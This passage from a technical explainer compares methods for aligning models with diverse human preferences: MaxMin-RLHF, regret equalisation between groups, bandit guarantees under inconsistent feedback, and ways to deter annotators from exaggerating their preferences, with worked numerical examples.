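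| Training method | Win rate, first group | Win rate, second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

When the larger group outnumbered the smaller one 10 to 1, training with a single reward left the smaller group worse off than the original model did. MaxMin-RLHF improved the results for both groups, so protecting the smaller group did not visibly harm the larger one.

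However, Chakraborty and colleagues describe the users behind the MaxMin reward models as evenly split between the groups, so the fairest comparison appears to be with the 1:1 model. MaxMin-RLHF did better than that model for all six groups, but by only 2.9 percentage points on average. With 50 prompts, the standard error of one win rate is about 7 points, so this test isn't convincing evidence that MaxMin-RLHF is better when the data are balanced. It also doesn't show how well the method sorts users when one group is rare.

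### Equalising regret between groups

Chidambaram and colleagues use a different fairness criterion to turn the separate policies learned by EM-DPO into a single policy. They minimise the largest regret of any group:

minimise over π the largest of V_g(π_g) − V_g(π),

where V_g is the value of a policy to group g and π_g is the best policy for that group.

This criterion suits preference data because regret doesn't depend on the constant that comparisons leave unknown, as explained in the last section. The DPO policies are therefore enough to calculate regret, and the shift in scores that could distort MaxMin-RLHF's choice doesn't affect this one.

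In the four-response example, group 1's best policy always gives A and group 2's always gives C. If the combined policy gives A with probability w and C otherwise, group 1's regret is 0.8(1 − w) and group 2's is 0.8w. Both equal 0.4 at w = 0.5. Group 1's utility is then 0.5 and group 2's is 0.6, compared with 0.55 each under the worst-off target. Group 2 receives more because its favourite response is worth more to it, which some people may consider a poor reason.

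Regret still depends on the scale of each group's utilities, which labels don't determine. If group 2's utilities doubled, its regret would be 1.6w, and equalising the two regrets would reduce A's share from 50% to 33%.

Neither this criterion nor the worst-off target accounts for group size. If group 1 contained 99% of users, minimising the largest regret would still give C half the time, and average utility would be 0.50, compared with 0.89 for always giving A. The sorting of annotators is therefore important, because if the algorithm puts a few careless annotators in their own group, that group influences the result as much as everyone else combined.

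*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* learns several reward functions, each with its own policy, instead of choosing a single compromise. The share of functions that prefer one response to another should match the share of annotators who do. Here, 60% of the weight could go to group 1's reward and 40% to group 2's. The method doesn't need annotators' identities, but the functions may not represent real groups, because very different populations can produce the same pairwise percentages.

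### Low regret from contradictory feedback

The targets above assume that each group has stable utilities. In *PRISM* (ICML 2026), Yang, Chen and Sanghavi prove that a learner can have low regret even when preferences are contradictory or cyclic. The name stands for "pluralistic reward inconsistency with structural monotonicity" and is unrelated to the PRISM dataset discussed earlier.

In their setting, a learner chooses j of n items in each episode, such as three products to recommend. It then observes a reward for each chosen item, such as whether someone clicked on it, and tries to maximise the total. An item's expected reward can depend on the other items in the set, so item X may do better than Y in one set and worse in another.

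Without some restriction, the learner could infer nothing about one set from results on another, and might have to try every set. *UCB Provably Learns From Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) therefore assumes that each item in the best set has at least as high an expected reward in every other set that contains it. This means that the items in the best set face their strongest competition there. The 2026 paper has the same upper bound and shares two authors with the 2023 paper, so its structural monotonicity appears to be the same condition under a new name.

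In one example, a customer sees three items and accepts at most one. Nikon, Canon and Sony have acceptance rates of 35%, 30% and 25% in any set. An item labelled only "Digital Camera" brings the total acceptance rate to 85% in any set that includes it. Its own rate is 49% when shown with Nikon and shoes, which is higher than Nikon's, but only 20% when shown with Nikon and Canon, which is lower than either brand's. The best set is the three brands, with a total of 90%, even though the generic item does better than any brand in many other sets.

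The algorithm ignores these interactions. It gives each item an index equal to its average reward so far plus an allowance for chance, then chooses the j items with the highest indices. The condition ensures that, apart from chance, an item from the best set never has a lower average reward than it would in that set, so its index stays high enough. Every wrong set earns less in total than the best one, which lowers the indices of its items. *Combinatorial Bandits without Total Order for Arms* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2021) shows that once the lowest index among the chosen items falls below the value of an item in the best set, the algorithm includes that item from then on.

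Ignoring constants, regret over K episodes is at most the smaller of

j³·n·log K/ε and j²·√(n·K·log K),

where ε is the gap between the best set and the next best. Yang, Chen and Sanghavi also prove a lower bound proportional to n·log K/ε, so the upper bound has close to the best possible growth when j is small.

In the camera example, ε is 0.05. With constants set to 1, the bound after a million episodes is about 45,000. Always offering a set that contains the generic item would lose 50,000, so the bound is only slightly lower than the loss from that simple strategy. After ten million episodes, the bound is about 52,000 and the simple strategy's loss is 500,000.

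In the 2021 simulations, the algorithm also had lower regret than two methods designed for consistent preferences. One of them permanently removes items that appear poor. When preferences were inconsistent, it removed an item that belonged to the best set, and its regret then grew in proportion to the number of episodes.

The best set may contain nothing that a minority of users likes. Suppose 60% of users like items 1 and 2, 40% like items 3 and 4, and the learner shows two items at a time. If users click on everything they like, showing items 1 and 2 gets a total of 1.2 clicks per user, while showing one item for each group gets 1.0. Each item's click rate is the same in every set, so the condition holds. The algorithm therefore learns to show items 1 and 2, and its regret against the stated target grows only slowly.

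Suppose instead that each user clicks on at most one item, choosing at random if they like two. The best set now contains one item for each group, because every user then has something to click on. But 60% of users click on item 1 when it is shown with item 3, and only 30% do when it is shown with item 2, which violates the condition. The algorithm might still find a good set, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

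A guarantee requires some condition. Yang, Sen and Sanghavi report in *Contextual Set Selection Under Human Feedback With Model Misspecification* that a standard algorithm for choosing sets can fail catastrophically when no consistent reward model fits the feedback.

### When annotators exaggerate

People who know how a developer will use their labels may try to influence the result. In the earlier two-response example, 60% of users slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. With a sharpness of β = 5, A wins 38% of comparisons and B's learned reward is 0.51 higher than A's.

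Suppose everyone in the majority decides to pick A every time instead of 62% of the time. A now wins 60% of comparisons, and the learned reward puts A ahead by 0.42. Each member of the majority gains 0.1, but average utility falls from 0.70 to 0.36.

This strategy is hard to detect because no one claims to prefer a response they dislike. These annotators also look more reliable because they now agree with their own earlier answers 100% of the time, up from 53%. A method that gives more weight to consistent annotators would therefore increase their influence.

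More detailed feedback gives annotators more room to exaggerate than a single forced choice, which can't express how strong a preference is. Park and colleagues consider annotators who spread probabilities over the possible answers to show how much they like each one. Suppose one annotator's honest report is 60% for A and 40% for B, and another's is 20% for A and 80% for B. Converting the probabilities to reward gaps and averaging them puts B ahead by 0.49. If the first annotator exaggerates and reports 99% for A, the average puts A ahead by 1.60.

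A group's opportunities to gain by misreporting also depend on the target. In the four-response example, suppose group 2 reports its utility for C honestly but claims that A, B and D are worthless to it. Average utility still selects A, but the worst-off target, the product and the largest regret all select C, which gives group 2 its full utility of 1.0 and leaves group 1 with 0.1.

A group can also gain under the average by lying more subtly. If group 2 reports utilities of 1 for B and C and 0 for A and D, the reported averages are 0.70 for B and 0.54 for A. The policy then chooses B, which raises group 2's true utility from 0.2 to 0.5.

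Park and colleagues propose charging annotators in a way that makes honesty their best strategy. They borrow a standard rule from auction theory, which charges each participant for the loss their report imposes on everyone else. Suppose one representative reports for group 2. If a lie changes the outcome from A to B, group 1 loses a total of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The representative would have to pay 0.24 for a gain of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the lie isn't worthwhile. An honest report leaves A in place, so the representative pays nothing.

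This remedy requires measuring utility and money on a common scale. Park and colleagues assume that an annotator's satisfaction equals a measure of how close the combined opinion is to their own, minus what they pay. Developers normally pay annotators, so they would probably deduct the charge from that pay. The charge would change annotators' behaviour only if they understood the rule.

The standard charge also fails against coordinated groups. Suppose all 40 people in group 2, out of 100 users, submit the same exaggerated report. B wins by such a large margin that removing any one report would not change the outcome, and each member's charge is therefore zero.

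Scoring each response by its median reported utility instead of the mean would prevent this. The median user belongs to group 1, so no report from group 2 can stop A from winning. But the rule resists group 2's exaggerations only because it ignores group 2's preferences. In the two-response example, it would also select A, which has an average utility 0.34 lower than the other response.

Another option is a lottery, in which the developer draws one user at random for each episode and gives everyone that user's favourite response. Users can't gain by exaggerating, because only the drawn user's favourite matters, and naming a false one can only make the result worse for that user. In the four-response example, the lottery gives A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, so expected utility is 0.58 for the majority and 0.52 for the minority. Average utility is 0.56, compared with 0.62 for always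 giving A. However, the lottery never gives a compromise that is no one's favourite, even if everyone values it at 0.9 and each alternative is worth nothing to half the population.
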